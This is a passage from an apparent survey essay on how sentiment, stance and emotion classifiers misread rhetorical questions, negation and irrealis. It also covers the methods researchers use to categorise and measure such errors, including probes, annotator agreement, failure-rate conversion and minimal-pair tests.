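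The main problem in "What recession?!" may be its implied negation rather than its question form. It means "There is no recession", which negates a negative word, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that commercial services often misread such negations. The same services also failed on most questions that the speaker answers with "No", which are similar to "Who buys at 205? Not me."

A more recent example comes from *KEMFF* (Yang, Liu and Zhu, 2026), which describes a model that predicts the sentiment towards one named person or thing in a text. The model combines RoBERTa with a parser's analysis of the grammar, a graph of the sentence's meaning, and a dictionary of word relations. It reached 76.37% accuracy on 692 tweets, half of them neutral. One of its errors was to label a negative tweet as neutral. The writer wanted someone to explain how Barack Obama had won a Nobel peace prize, and added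 "maybe i'll win one next year then".

Neutral is the right label for a sincere request for an explanation, so the model may have taken the question literally. It may also have defaulted to neutral because half of its training tweets were neutral. Yang and colleagues attribute the error to both the rhetorical question and the tweet's sarcasm. The tweet is one of five errors they selected, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

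The third case comes from *Topic adversarial neural network for cross-topic cyberbullying detection* (2025), in which Xiong, Liu and colleagues trained a BERT-based model to detect bullying in comments from the Chinese platforms Weibo and Tieba. The model missed 154 of 544 bullying comments and wrongly flagged 117 of 1,908 harmless ones. One missed comment, about a couple, begins "Are these two ever going to be done?" Xiong and colleagues attribute the miss to the lack of openly negative words and to the model's failure to detect the tone of the rhetorical question.

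That explanation is only partly convincing, because the commenter goes on to tell the couple to hurry up and break up, and says that no one cares whether they stay together. The model missed the hostility in these plain statements too.

No published study seems to give a failure rate for the polarity of rhetorical questions, for any model from 2025 or 2026.

### Recognising a rhetorical question

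There is much more evidence on recognizing rhetorical questions. *Are you serious?* (2017), an early study, first separates rhetorical questions from requests for facts in online debates, using 1,020 of each, and then separates sarcastic rhetorical questions from other rhetorical questions. Its examples of factual questions include "How do you justify claims about covering only a fraction more?", which many people would take as a challenge.

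Ikumariegbe and colleagues built a harder test, SRAQ, from Reddit discussions. They chose questions ending in "Why", "What", "Why not", "So" or "How", because people use these both rhetorically and as real questions, and had two graduate students label them as one or the other in context. The students' agreement on the 500 questions they both labelled was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the questions are unclear to people as well.

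The table shows results on the 484 test questions, about two-thirds of which are rhetorical. The models saw the paragraph around each question.

| Model | Macro F1 | Rhetorical questions recognised | Real questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "rhetorical" | 0.40 | 100% | 0% |
| RoBERTa sentiment classifier | 0.57 | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.65 | 55% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 76% | 72% |
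| o3 | 0.74 | 73% | 78% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on SRAQ | 0.79 | 77% | 86% |

All of these models are now at least a year old. Most of the GPT and o3 errors are rhetorical questions mistaken for real ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o, for instance, made this mistake 72 times and the opposite mistake only 23 times. Ikumariegbe and colleagues found that the missed rhetorical questions often expressed a challenge, disbelief or sarcasm. This is a problem for sentiment analysis because those are the rhetorical questions most likely to carry an opinion.

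The researchers included the sentiment classifier in the table to test whether sentiment alone would identify rhetorical questions. They counted its positive and negative labels as "rhetorical" and its neutral labels as "real". It did little better than guessing, which scores 0.49. It gave a neutral label to 44% of the paragraphs containing a rhetorical question, and some of those labels are probably correct. One student on Reddit describes planning a degree in public health, writes "Why?", and then explains that it was the way to help the most people. The question is rhetorical, but it only introduces the explanation.

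Detection is also less useful where rhetorical questions are rare. They make up about 6% of the questions in one collection of spoken dialogue that Ikumariegbe and colleagues list. At the fine-tuned GPT-4o's success rates, the model would find 46 of the 60 rhetorical questions in a sample of 1,000 from that collection, but it would also flag about 130 of the 940 real ones. Roughly three out of four flagged questions would therefore be real. The true share is probably lower, because SRAQ deliberately includes ambiguous questions. Still, a program that reversed the polarity of every flagged question could easily introduce more errors than it fixed.

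### Degrees of negation in Chinese

In *Research on Automatic Recognition of Rhetorical Questions' Types in Modern Chinese Texts* (2024), Li and Li argue that real and rhetorical questions lie on a continuum, along which a question becomes less of a question and more of a denial. They studied one pattern, "bushi … ma?" (roughly "isn't it that …?"). For example, "Ni bushi jide ma?" implies that the listener has forgotten something.

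Experts sorted 1,002 uses of the pattern, taken from recorded conversations and phone calls, into four classes. From most to least negative, these are "questioning", which denies something; "awakening", which reminds the listener of background; "discovering", which draws an inference; and "constantly changing", which the paper hardly explains.

Li and Li trained several small networks on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. They recommend a convolutional network, the type to which Hu and colleagues added the "but" rule, with an accuracy of 53.12%. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of test sentences:

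| Class | Test sentences | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 59 | 15 |
| Awakening | 140 | 117 |
| Discovering | 33 | 2 |
| Constantly changing | 24 | 2 |
| Total | 256 | 136 |

A program that always answered "awakening" would get 140 right, four more than the recommended network. One of the other networks did this and scored 54.69%, and a third, which almost always did, scored 55.08%. Li and Li prefer the convolutional network because it sometimes identifies the other classes, which is reasonable, but 19 correct out of 116 is a poor result. The paper also reports 97.22% accuracy for the same network, but this was on the sentences it had trained on, so it shows only that the network could memorise them.

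Classes that mark the degree of negation would give a sentiment classifier only part of what it needs, because it has to combine that degree with the polarity of what the speaker is denying. For example, "Isn't it that you hate this place?" could strongly deny a negative claim, and so be positive about the place.

### What a language model represents

A language model might encode internally that a question is rhetorical even if the model's answer doesn't reflect this. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) looks for such information inside several open-weight models, mainly Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

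At each layer, a language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists as input. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high score means "rhetorical". The model stays unchanged. Because the probe is so simple, accurate results suggest that the lists already contained information about whether a question is rhetorical, in an accessible form.

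The simplest of the three probes that Yao and colleagues used takes its weights from averages:

weights = average list for rhetorical questions − average list for real questions

If the lists had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for rhetorical questions and (1, 0) for real ones, the weights would be the difference, (2, 1). A new question with the list (2, 2) would score 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6 and one with (1, 1) would score 3, so the probe would rank the first as more rhetorical. Researchers call the weights a direction because they can be pictured as an arrow pointing from real questions towards rhetorical ones. The other two probes learn their weights from labelled examples.

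The questions came from two collections, SRAQ and a set of 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the tweet before it. The researchers evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random rhetorical question a higher score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The trained probes reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter questions and 0.8 to 0.85 on SRAQ. When the researchers trained a probe on one collection and tested it on the other, it still reached around 0.7 to 0.8. ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, did worse, with the averaging probe peaking at about 0.65 on Twitter and 0.70 on SRAQ, compared with roughly 0.8 for the larger models. That matters because many sentiment classifiers are fine-tuned from BERT-type models, though the researchers probed only one of the places where such a model might store the information.

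The probes' scores of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other collection suggest that they had found a common signal, but their directions were quite different. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was only about 0.2 to 0.4. The rankings differed too. When Yao and colleagues compared the 20% of questions that each probe ranked as most rhetorical, the two lists often shared fewer than a third of their questions, compared with the fifth expected by chance.

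The top-ranked examples suggest why. The SRAQ direction ranked long arguments built around questions highest, such as a comment on human vanity that includes "Who but us cares?" The Twitter direction ranked short, conversational questions highest, such as a joke at the end of some legal advice. Its second-ranked example was a comment with questions about a couple's visiting rights, which annotators judged to be real questions. The researchers conclude that models represent rhetorical questions along several directions, each picking up different cues.

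That may well be right, but small training samples could also explain part of the difference. The SRAQ probes were trained on only 384 questions, and two probes trained on samples this small will differ even if there is just one underlying signal. Training probes on two halves of the same collection would show how much they differ for this reason alone.

The position of the question in the text may also matter, because the probes use the list of numbers the model computes for the last word. In the Twitter data the question always comes last, but in SRAQ's Reddit comments the writer often continues after it. Among SRAQ's "Why" questions, 57% of the real ones ended the comment, compared with 9% of the rhetorical ones. An SRAQ probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting whether the text ends with a question, but this would be useless on Twitter. The probe could also rely on length. The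 comments that the SRAQ direction ranked in its top 1% averaged 189 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average SRAQ paragraph has 58.5.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether a direction affects what the model writes. They had Qwen3-32B write a follow-up question to each of 400 tweets while they added the averaging probe's direction to its internal state. GPT-5.1 rated the questions from 1 (purely informational) to 10 (strongly rhetorical). Adding the direction strongly raised the average rating to about 7 at several layers. The direction therefore influences the model's wording, though the rating instructions also rewarded a persuasive tone, which is not quite the same as being rhetorical.

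The study does not cover polarity. A good probe for rhetorical questions should score both "What recession?!" and "Who buys at 205?" high, although the first is optimistic and the second pessimistic.

### Arguments for and against

The most recent large count of errors that includes rhetorical questions comes from argument classification rather than sentiment analysis. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on whether a sentence argues for a position, against it, or neither. A sentence's stance can differ from its sentiment. "These killers are monsters" is harshly negative, but in a debate about the death penalty it probably counts as support.

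The sentences came from online texts on eight topics, including abortion, nuclear energy and school uniforms. GPT-5.2, the best model on average, matched the human labels in 78.0% of cases. Always answering "no argument" would have scored about 56%.

The researchers sorted the errors by label and answer, for example sentences labelled "against" that a model called "for". The most common error was classifying a sentence as an argument when the annotators had not. For the three models with the best scores (GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and a DeepSeek version of Llama), the researchers also sorted the errors by the linguistic feature that seemed responsible.

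| Suspected cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Contrast, with words such as "but" or "although" | 6,876 |
| Factual statement taken as mere information | 2,030 |
| Counterfactual or ironic reasoning | 1,392 |
| Inference, with words such as "because" | 1,291 |
| Context from outside the text | 1,146 |
| Implicit criticism | 813 |
| Meaning that the text doesn't support | 685 |
| Emotional or informal language | 617 |
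| Unclear "it", "this" or "that" | 433 |
| Several negations | 154 |

Pietroń and colleagues give no separate count for rhetorical questions, which they discuss together with implicit criticism and counterfactuals. In their example, the writer opposes school uniforms by asking, if students don't like them, "why should we force them to wear these garments anyway?" gpt-oss-120b answered "no argument", much as *KEMFF* labelled the Obama tweet neutral.

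Another rhetorical question appears in the inference category: "Should we ban birth control altogether then since we'd be killing a 'human'?" The writer is mocking an argument against abortion, but the DeepSeek model took the question as opposition to abortion. The model found an argument but got its direction wrong, which is the more serious of the two mistakes. Since rhetorical questions appear in more than one category, adding the published counts wouldn't give their total.

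Of the three models, gpt-oss-120b was the weakest at recognising rhetorical questions, irony and implicit criticism. GPT-5.2 was the best at identifying what a writer was implying, but had more trouble with contrasts and complicated arguments.

The counts are hard to compare because the researchers, like Barnes and colleagues, don't report how often each feature occurs in the sentences that the models got right. The large figure for contrast also overstates how often the models misread concessions. In 4,342 of the 6,876 cases, the model found an argument in a sentence that the annotators had labelled "no argument", rather than picking the wrong half of a concession.

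The example for several negations is a claim that lower murder rates in places without the death penalty are "not evidence of the failure of deterrence". This defends the death penalty, but according to the paper's error code, the annotators labelled it "against". Either the label or the code seems to be wrong.

Pietroń and colleagues checked how many of the models' apparent errors were real, but only for sentences about abortion. An annotator relabelled the 442 sentences on which GPT-5.2's answer differed from the original label. The new label matched GPT-5.2's answer in 87 cases, nearly all of them borderline. The other 355 look like real errors. If the labels on the remaining 1,558 sentences were correct, GPT-5.2's accuracy on this topic would rise from about 78% to 82%. The researchers recommend that future annotation guidelines state how to label rhetorical questions and implicit arguments,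 because annotators who follow different rules will disagree about them however well they understand the text.

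## How error categories are identified and measured

Counts of errors by feature, like those of Pietroń and colleagues, can't show which constructions are hardest for a classifier, because common constructions appear in more errors.

Most studies of classifier errors follow one of four procedures.

| Procedure | What the researchers start with | When they choose the categories | What the percentage is a share of |
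|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating shared errors | Sentences that several classifiers got wrong | Usually after reading some errors | All the collected errors |
| Templates | A construction they want to test | Before running the classifier | Generated sentences of one type |
| Minimal edits | A real sentence, which they change slightly | Before running the classifier | Edited pairs |
| Automatic tags | A classifier's answers on a whole test set | Often after reading some errors | All sentences with the tag |

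CheckList uses templates to measure how often a classifier fails on a given construction. Google's classifier, for example, failed on 54% of sentences like "The food is not poor." Barnes and colleagues instead annotated errors that classifiers shared and found that about 9% contained a negation. People often misread this percentage of errors as a failure rate.

### From a share of errors to a failure rate

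Converting between the share of errors that contain a feature and the error rate on texts with that feature also requires the share of all texts that contain the feature and the overall error rate.

failure rate = (feature's share among errors ÷ feature's share among all texts) × errors' share of all texts

A category's concentration ratio is its share of the misread posts divided by its share of all posts. Multiplying this ratio by the share of all posts that were misread gives the category's failure rate. Xing and colleagues report the figures needed to calculate this for investors' posts. Irrealis appeared in 5.73% of the 384 misread posts and in 1.75% of all test posts, a ratio of 3.3. The misread posts were 6.2% of the 6,218 test posts, so the failure rate for irrealis is 3.3 × 6.2%, or about 20%. In counts, about 109 test posts contained irrealis, and 22 of them were misread.

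The same calculation for all six features changes their order.

| Feature | Share of misread posts | Concentration ratio | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several possible targets | 14.6% | 7.0 | 43% |
| Unrecognised words | 10.9% | 1.2 | 7% |
| Opinion about someone else's opinion | 10.2% | 5.1 | 31% |
| Rhetoric | 6.5% | 3.3 | 21% |
| Irrealis | 5.7% | 3.3 | 20% |
| Facts outside the text | 5.2% | 2.6 | 16% |

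Unrecognised words appear in almost twice as many misread posts as irrealis does because they are more common, but a post with irrealis is nearly three times as likely to be misread as one with unrecognised words.

The 20% failure rate is rough. Xing and colleagues call the 1.75% an estimate and don't explain how they arrived at it. For the Yelp reviews, they read 384 random texts. If they did the same for the posts, 1.75% corresponds to about seven posts, which is compatible with a true share of about 0.7% to 3.7%. The failure rate could then be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

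The 20% is the share of irrealis posts that entered the set. A post entered only if most or all of the eight classifiers got it wrong, so the 20% is not the error rate of any one classifier. The classifiers misread 28% of all posts on average, so most of them probably misread more than 20% of the irrealis posts. The right comparison for the 20% is the 5.9% of posts without irrealis that entered the same set.

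The stricter rule for negative posts could distort that comparison if irrealis posts were negative more often than other posts, because 8.8% of negative posts entered the set, compared with 5.2% of positive ones. But even if every irrealis post were negative, the label alone would explain a rate of only 8.8%.

The failure rate can't be calculated for the Yelp reviews because the 384 misread reviews were sampled from a larger set of shared errors whose size the paper doesn't give. The concentration ratio for irrealis was higher in the reviews (6.7) than in the posts, but if 2% of all reviews were shared errors, the failure rate would be about 13%, lower than for the posts.

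### Sorting the errors that every classifier made

De Andrade and colleagues organised their hand annotation of shared errors more carefully than most researchers do. All five of their classifiers misclassified the same 216 Amazon reviews, along with 120 and 85 reviews from the two film collections. The researchers drafted their categories on small batches of these errors, then excluded those batches when they drew 60 new errors from each collection.

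Eight volunteers, four from computer science and four from linguistics, sorted the reviews, with two from each field reading each one. They first judged whether the model or the original label was wrong, then picked one reason from a list.

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm | "Final verdict: you've seen it all before." |
| Ambivalence | "Expensive but won't oxidize metal. Maybe better than soap" |
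| Too few cues in the text | "Big biggg large shoes as expected and loose fitting" |
| Wrong prediction despite available cues | "A film of precious increments artfully camouflaged as everyday activities" |
| Wrong original label | A broken rope in a review labelled positive |
| None of the above | |

In another round, the evaluators chose among ten linguistic categories for the reviews with available cues: amplifiers, reducers, comparison, contrast, idiom, modality, negation, non-standard spelling, new expressions and world knowledge. World knowledge accounted for a third of these errors in one film collection, while idioms and new expressions accounted for 38% in the other. These percentages are based on very small samples, since the two collections had only 22 and 16 reviews in this round.

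Requiring every classifier to get a review wrong is also a fairly weak filter, because the five classifiers were so similar. They were BERT and four others that worked from BERT's representation of each review, and their scores on the Amazon reviews were within 0.2 points of one another. They were practically one model with five output layers, so the collection shows which reviews are hard for BERT. Barnes and colleagues applied a stricter filter by including a bag-of-words model.

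The same doubt applies to a study of software developers' messages. In *Revisiting Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering*, Zhang, Irsan and colleagues (2023) tested three language models: Llama 2-Chat, and Vicuna and WizardLM, which are both fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. The 584 test messages came from code reviews, app reviews, bug reports and programming forums. All three models failed on the same 82 messages when given only an instruction, and on 69 when also given five examples. They failed on 46 messages (7.9%) both times.

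Two of the researchers sorted these 46 independently, using categories from earlier work, and then settled their differences by discussion.

| Category | Messages |
|---|---|
| Polar fact: a plain fact that most people would welcome or regret | 16 |
| Subjectivity in annotation | 13 |
| General error: the model missed an obvious clue | 8 |
| Politeness, such as "sorry" or "thanks" | 5 |
| Implicit polarity | 4 |

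More than half of these messages, the 29 in the top two rows, are hard mainly because people label them differently. For example, GitHub's annotators labelled polar facts neutral, while Jira's labelled them negative. A model given only an instruction has no information about which convention applies. Only the eight general errors are clearly model mistakes.

None of the five categories is grammatical, although grammar plays a part in several of the messages. One message, "Less likely to be blocked by paranoid firewall configurations", is a comparison with a negative verb. Its original label is negative, but the researchers read it as positive and filed it under subjectivity. They filed another, "it did not cause message loss just unnecessary retransmits", under implicit polarity, although it contains a negation. In Barnes and colleagues' scheme, the first would probably count as a comparative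 and the second as a negation.

### Tagging a whole test set

Hand annotation is too slow for thousands of sentences, so some researchers use a program to look for features. Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* for a related task, in which a model labels each utterance in a dialogue with an emotion such as anger, joy or neutral.

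Researchers in one study read 300 misclassified utterances, 100 from each of three collections, and noticed many negations, exclamations, interjections and short replies. They then wrote simple rules to tag every utterance in the test sets. For example, they tagged an utterance as a negation if it contained a word like "not" or "don't", and as an exclamation if it contained an exclamation mark. They then counted how often the utterances with each tag were misclassified. In DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, four open-weight language models misclassified around 45–50% of the utterances with a negation or an exclamation mark.

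This is a true failure rate, not a share of errors, but the main paper gives no rate for utterances without negation for comparison. The models' weighted F1 on DailyDialog, which averages the scores for each emotion weighted by how common it is, ranged from 0.63 to 0.77. That would fit an overall error rate anywhere from about a quarter to nearly a half, so negation might raise the error rate a great deal for the best model and hardly at all for the weakest.

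Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret. About 83% of the utterances in DailyDialog are neutral, and the models did much better on these than on emotional ones. People mostly use exclamation marks when they are excited or upset, so utterances with the exclamation tag would have a high error rate even if the punctuation itself caused the models no trouble.

The rules also give the same tag to "I'm not happy" and to an utterance in which "not" has nothing to do with the speaker's feelings. Irrelevant negations were common among the sentences that classifiers got right in Barnes and colleagues' comparison, so grouping relevant and irrelevant negations together probably hides part of the effect of negation.

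### Agreement between annotators

Every hand-made category depends on someone's judgement, and the usual check is whether other people make the same one. Plain percentages of agreement are misleading because some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 85 of 100 reviews. If each calls half the reviews positive, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. If each calls 80% of them positive, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.53, even though they still agree on 85 reviews.

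De Andrade and colleagues reported consensus without correcting for chance agreement, and two votes out of four could count as consensus. One can calculate how often four people answering at random would reach that standard.

| Question | Options | Lowest reported consensus | Consensus from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the model or the label wrong? | 3 | 86.7% | 78% |
| For what reason? | 6 | 81.7% | 65% |
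| Which linguistic feature? | 10 | 86.5% | 47% |

Measured by consensus percentages, the four evaluators barely beat chance on the easiest question. This reflects a weakness in the measure more than poor agreement, because all four gave the same answer to that question for 33 of the 60 Amazon reviews, and random answers would produce about two such cases.

Ben Khalifa and colleagues used kappa to test whether their models or the labels were at fault. Four people relabelled 200 utterances from each of four collections, and the original label counted as a fifth vote. Average kappa was 0.43 for the best collection, 0.29 for DailyDialog and 0.14 for the worst. There was strong agreement on only 35% of the utterances, most of them neutral. The researchers then counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any of the human labels, and eight language models scored between 81% and 97% on DailyDialog.

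The relabelling makes it likely that many of the apparent errors are matters of opinion. The high scores are weaker evidence, because more answers count as correct when people disagree more. If the five votes cover three of the seven emotions, a random guess is right 43% of the time. The researchers looked at some of the utterances behind the failure patterns and found several readings plausible, but they did not compare human agreement on utterances with and without a negation. The test therefore does not settle whether negated utterances are more ambiguous than others or the models misread them for other reasons.

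Sentiment labels can be much more consistent than this. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (Alim, Tamim and colleagues, 2026), two native speakers labeled each of about 200,000 Bangla comments on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh as positive, neutral or negative, and a senior annotator decided disagreements. Kappa was 0.73. Three labels leave less room for disagreement than six or seven emotions. The annotators had also trained together and worked from written guidance on sarcasm and rhetorical questions, on which untrained people tend to disagree.

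### Overlapping categories and categories chosen afterwards

Most difficult sentences fit more than one category. De Andrade and colleagues put "Even in this less-than-magic kingdom, reese rules" under new expressions because of the hyphenated word. But it also contains "less", one of their reducers, and a reader needs to know about Disney's Magic Kingdom to follow the joke. The form their evaluators filled in allowed only one choice per question. Because no evaluator complained in writing, they infer that none noticed any overlap, but people filling in a form often pick the nearest option.

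Allowing several labels per error, as Barnes and colleagues did, avoids the forced choice but makes the counts add up to more than the number of errors. It also attributes one error to several causes. For example, "Oh no!" would receive four of Ben Khalifa and colleagues' tags (negation, exclamation, interjection and shortness), so misreading it would raise all four error rates.

Another problem is using the same errors to define the categories and to count them. In any few hundred sentences, some features will be unusually common by chance, and readers notice those. De Andrade and colleagues avoided this by excluding from the counts the batches they used to draft the categories. Taking the categories from earlier work also avoids it, but then nobody discovers new types of error, and errors that don't fit end up under a heading like "general error".

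Xing and colleagues found their six features in the misread posts and then counted them in the same posts. They did not choose the features with their Yelp reviews in mind, so those reviews provide an unplanned check. In the reviews, five of the features had concentration ratios of only 1.0 to 1.6, although four of those five had ratios of 2.6 or higher in the posts. Some of the drop is probably due to real differences between share tips and restaurant reviews, but some may be due to luck in the original choice of features. Irrealis is the only feature that passed this check, which makes its result the most trustworthy of the six.

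### Which procedures can show cause

A feature can be common among errors without causing any of them. Conditional sentences tend to be long, for instance, and their length might be what confuses the classifier. To test whether a feature causes errors, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same.

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2017 competition in which "builders" submitted sentiment classifiers and "breakers" tried to make them fail. Each breaker team took real sentences from film reviews and made a small change to each, so that the original and the changed version formed a minimal pair. A pair broke a classifier if it got one sentence right and the other wrong. The change also had to be specific enough for the organisers to identify what had caused the failure.

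*Breaking NLP* (Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) describes how one breaker team wrote 99 pairs and tested six classifiers on them, all older than BERT. One was the tree-based network of Socher and colleagues, and the others were convolutional networks and models that count short word sequences. The team's edits changed grammar and word forms, meaning, conversational implication, or the world knowledge a reader needs. These are some of its most effective edits.

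| Original | Edited version | Classifiers that misread the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| "has not quite brought it off" (negative) | "has quite brought it off" (positive) | 4 of 6 |
| "remarkably convincing" (positive) | "remarkably unconvincing" (negative) | 4 of 6 |
| praise, "but" complaint (negative) | complaint, "but" praise (positive) | 4 of 6 |
| "could have been a family blockbuster" (negative) | "should have been a family blockbuster" (positive) | 5 of 6 |
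| made me laugh "harder than any movie" (positive) | "less than any movie" (negative) | 6 of 6 |
| Russell is terrific (positive) | Russell is "terrific" (negative) | 6 of 6 |

On average, each pair broke 72.6% of the classifiers. Edits to conversational implication, which include the scare quotes and the reversed "but" sentences, were the most effective, and edits involving world knowledge were the least effective.

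For pairs whose two sentences have opposite labels, the break rate is the percentage of edits to which the classifier didn't react, at least if it uses only two labels. A classifier that gives both sentences the same label must be right about one and wrong about the other, so it always breaks. One that changes its label never breaks, even if it is wrong both times. Guessing would give a break rate of 50%. The edit changed the correct label in 87 of the 99 pairs, and 72 of those pairs broke more than half of the classifiers, so the classifiers mostly failed to react to these edits. None of the 12 pairs whose label stayed the same broke more than half.

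Ettinger and colleagues give much lower break rates, between 24% and 29% for each classifier over the pairs of all four breaker teams. The two papers probably count differently. The organisers scored a breaker team by multiplying each classifier's accuracy by its break rate and averaging the results, and Mahler and colleagues scored 28.7%. A break rate of 72.6% would then imply an average accuracy of only about 39%, which is worse than guessing. If the organisers divided by the number of sentences instead of pairs, the break rate halves to 36.3% and the implied accuracy is a believable 79%.

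A minimal pair measures errors reliably only if its labels are correct. The team labelled "should have been a family blockbuster" positive, presumably because the film deserved to succeed, and five classifiers were marked wrong for disagreeing. Many readers would think the sentence expresses disappointment, like the review quoted by Pang and colleagues that says a film "should be brilliant". The team also labelled "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" negative, which is debatable. That pair broke no classifier, and the team later regretted including it because a program that only detected the word "worst" would pass. Ettinger and colleagues found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended having outsiders check them.

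The edit also has to be small. The team turned "a grim excuse for a romantic comedy" into "a grimly compelling horror film", which changes the genre and adds a word of praise. If a classifier fails on the new version, either change could be responsible. Reversing the two halves of a "but" sentence is a much cleaner edit because it changes only the word order. However, this doesn't always change the label. The team still considered "Big on slogans, but low on personality" negative after swapping its halves.

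The other weakness is the small number of pairs. Only two tested scare quotes. Mahler and colleagues found it hard to write 100 pairs from about 500 sentences, and two of the other teams produced only half as many. Mahler and colleagues ran no significance tests because they doubted that their examples were representative. Their pairs can show that an edit caused a particular classifier to fail on a particular sentence, but not how often the construction causes errors in ordinary reviews.

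Templates can also show what causes an error if they come in matched sets. CheckList's questions ending in "Yes" and "No" differ only in their last word, so that word must cause any difference in failure rates. An unmatched template shows only that a classifier fails on that sentence type, and the cause could be an unusual noun or an awkward phrase.

Changing one thing at a time can also reveal causes of error outside the sentence. Alim and colleagues trained the same models once on comments alone and once on comments with the posts they answered. Adding the post raised the accuracy of BanglaBERT, a BERT-type model for Bangla, from 64.2% to 74.7%, and three other models gained between 7 and 10 points. "We know who is doing this" is hard to label alone, but under a post about a family forced from its home it is clearly an accusation. If the researchers had only sorted the errors by hand, they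 might have classed many of these comments as implicit criticism and attributed the errors to the wording.

Hand annotation and automatic tags can't separate causes in this way, but they find constructions in real text that are worth testing and that people inventing edits may never think of. Xing and colleagues' 22 irrealis posts would be a good set for combining the two approaches. A researcher could rewrite each post as a direct statement, keep its sentiment words wherever possible, and have several people label both versions without seeing the writer's own label. If the classifiers misread a post only in its original wording, the error would be caused by irrealis.
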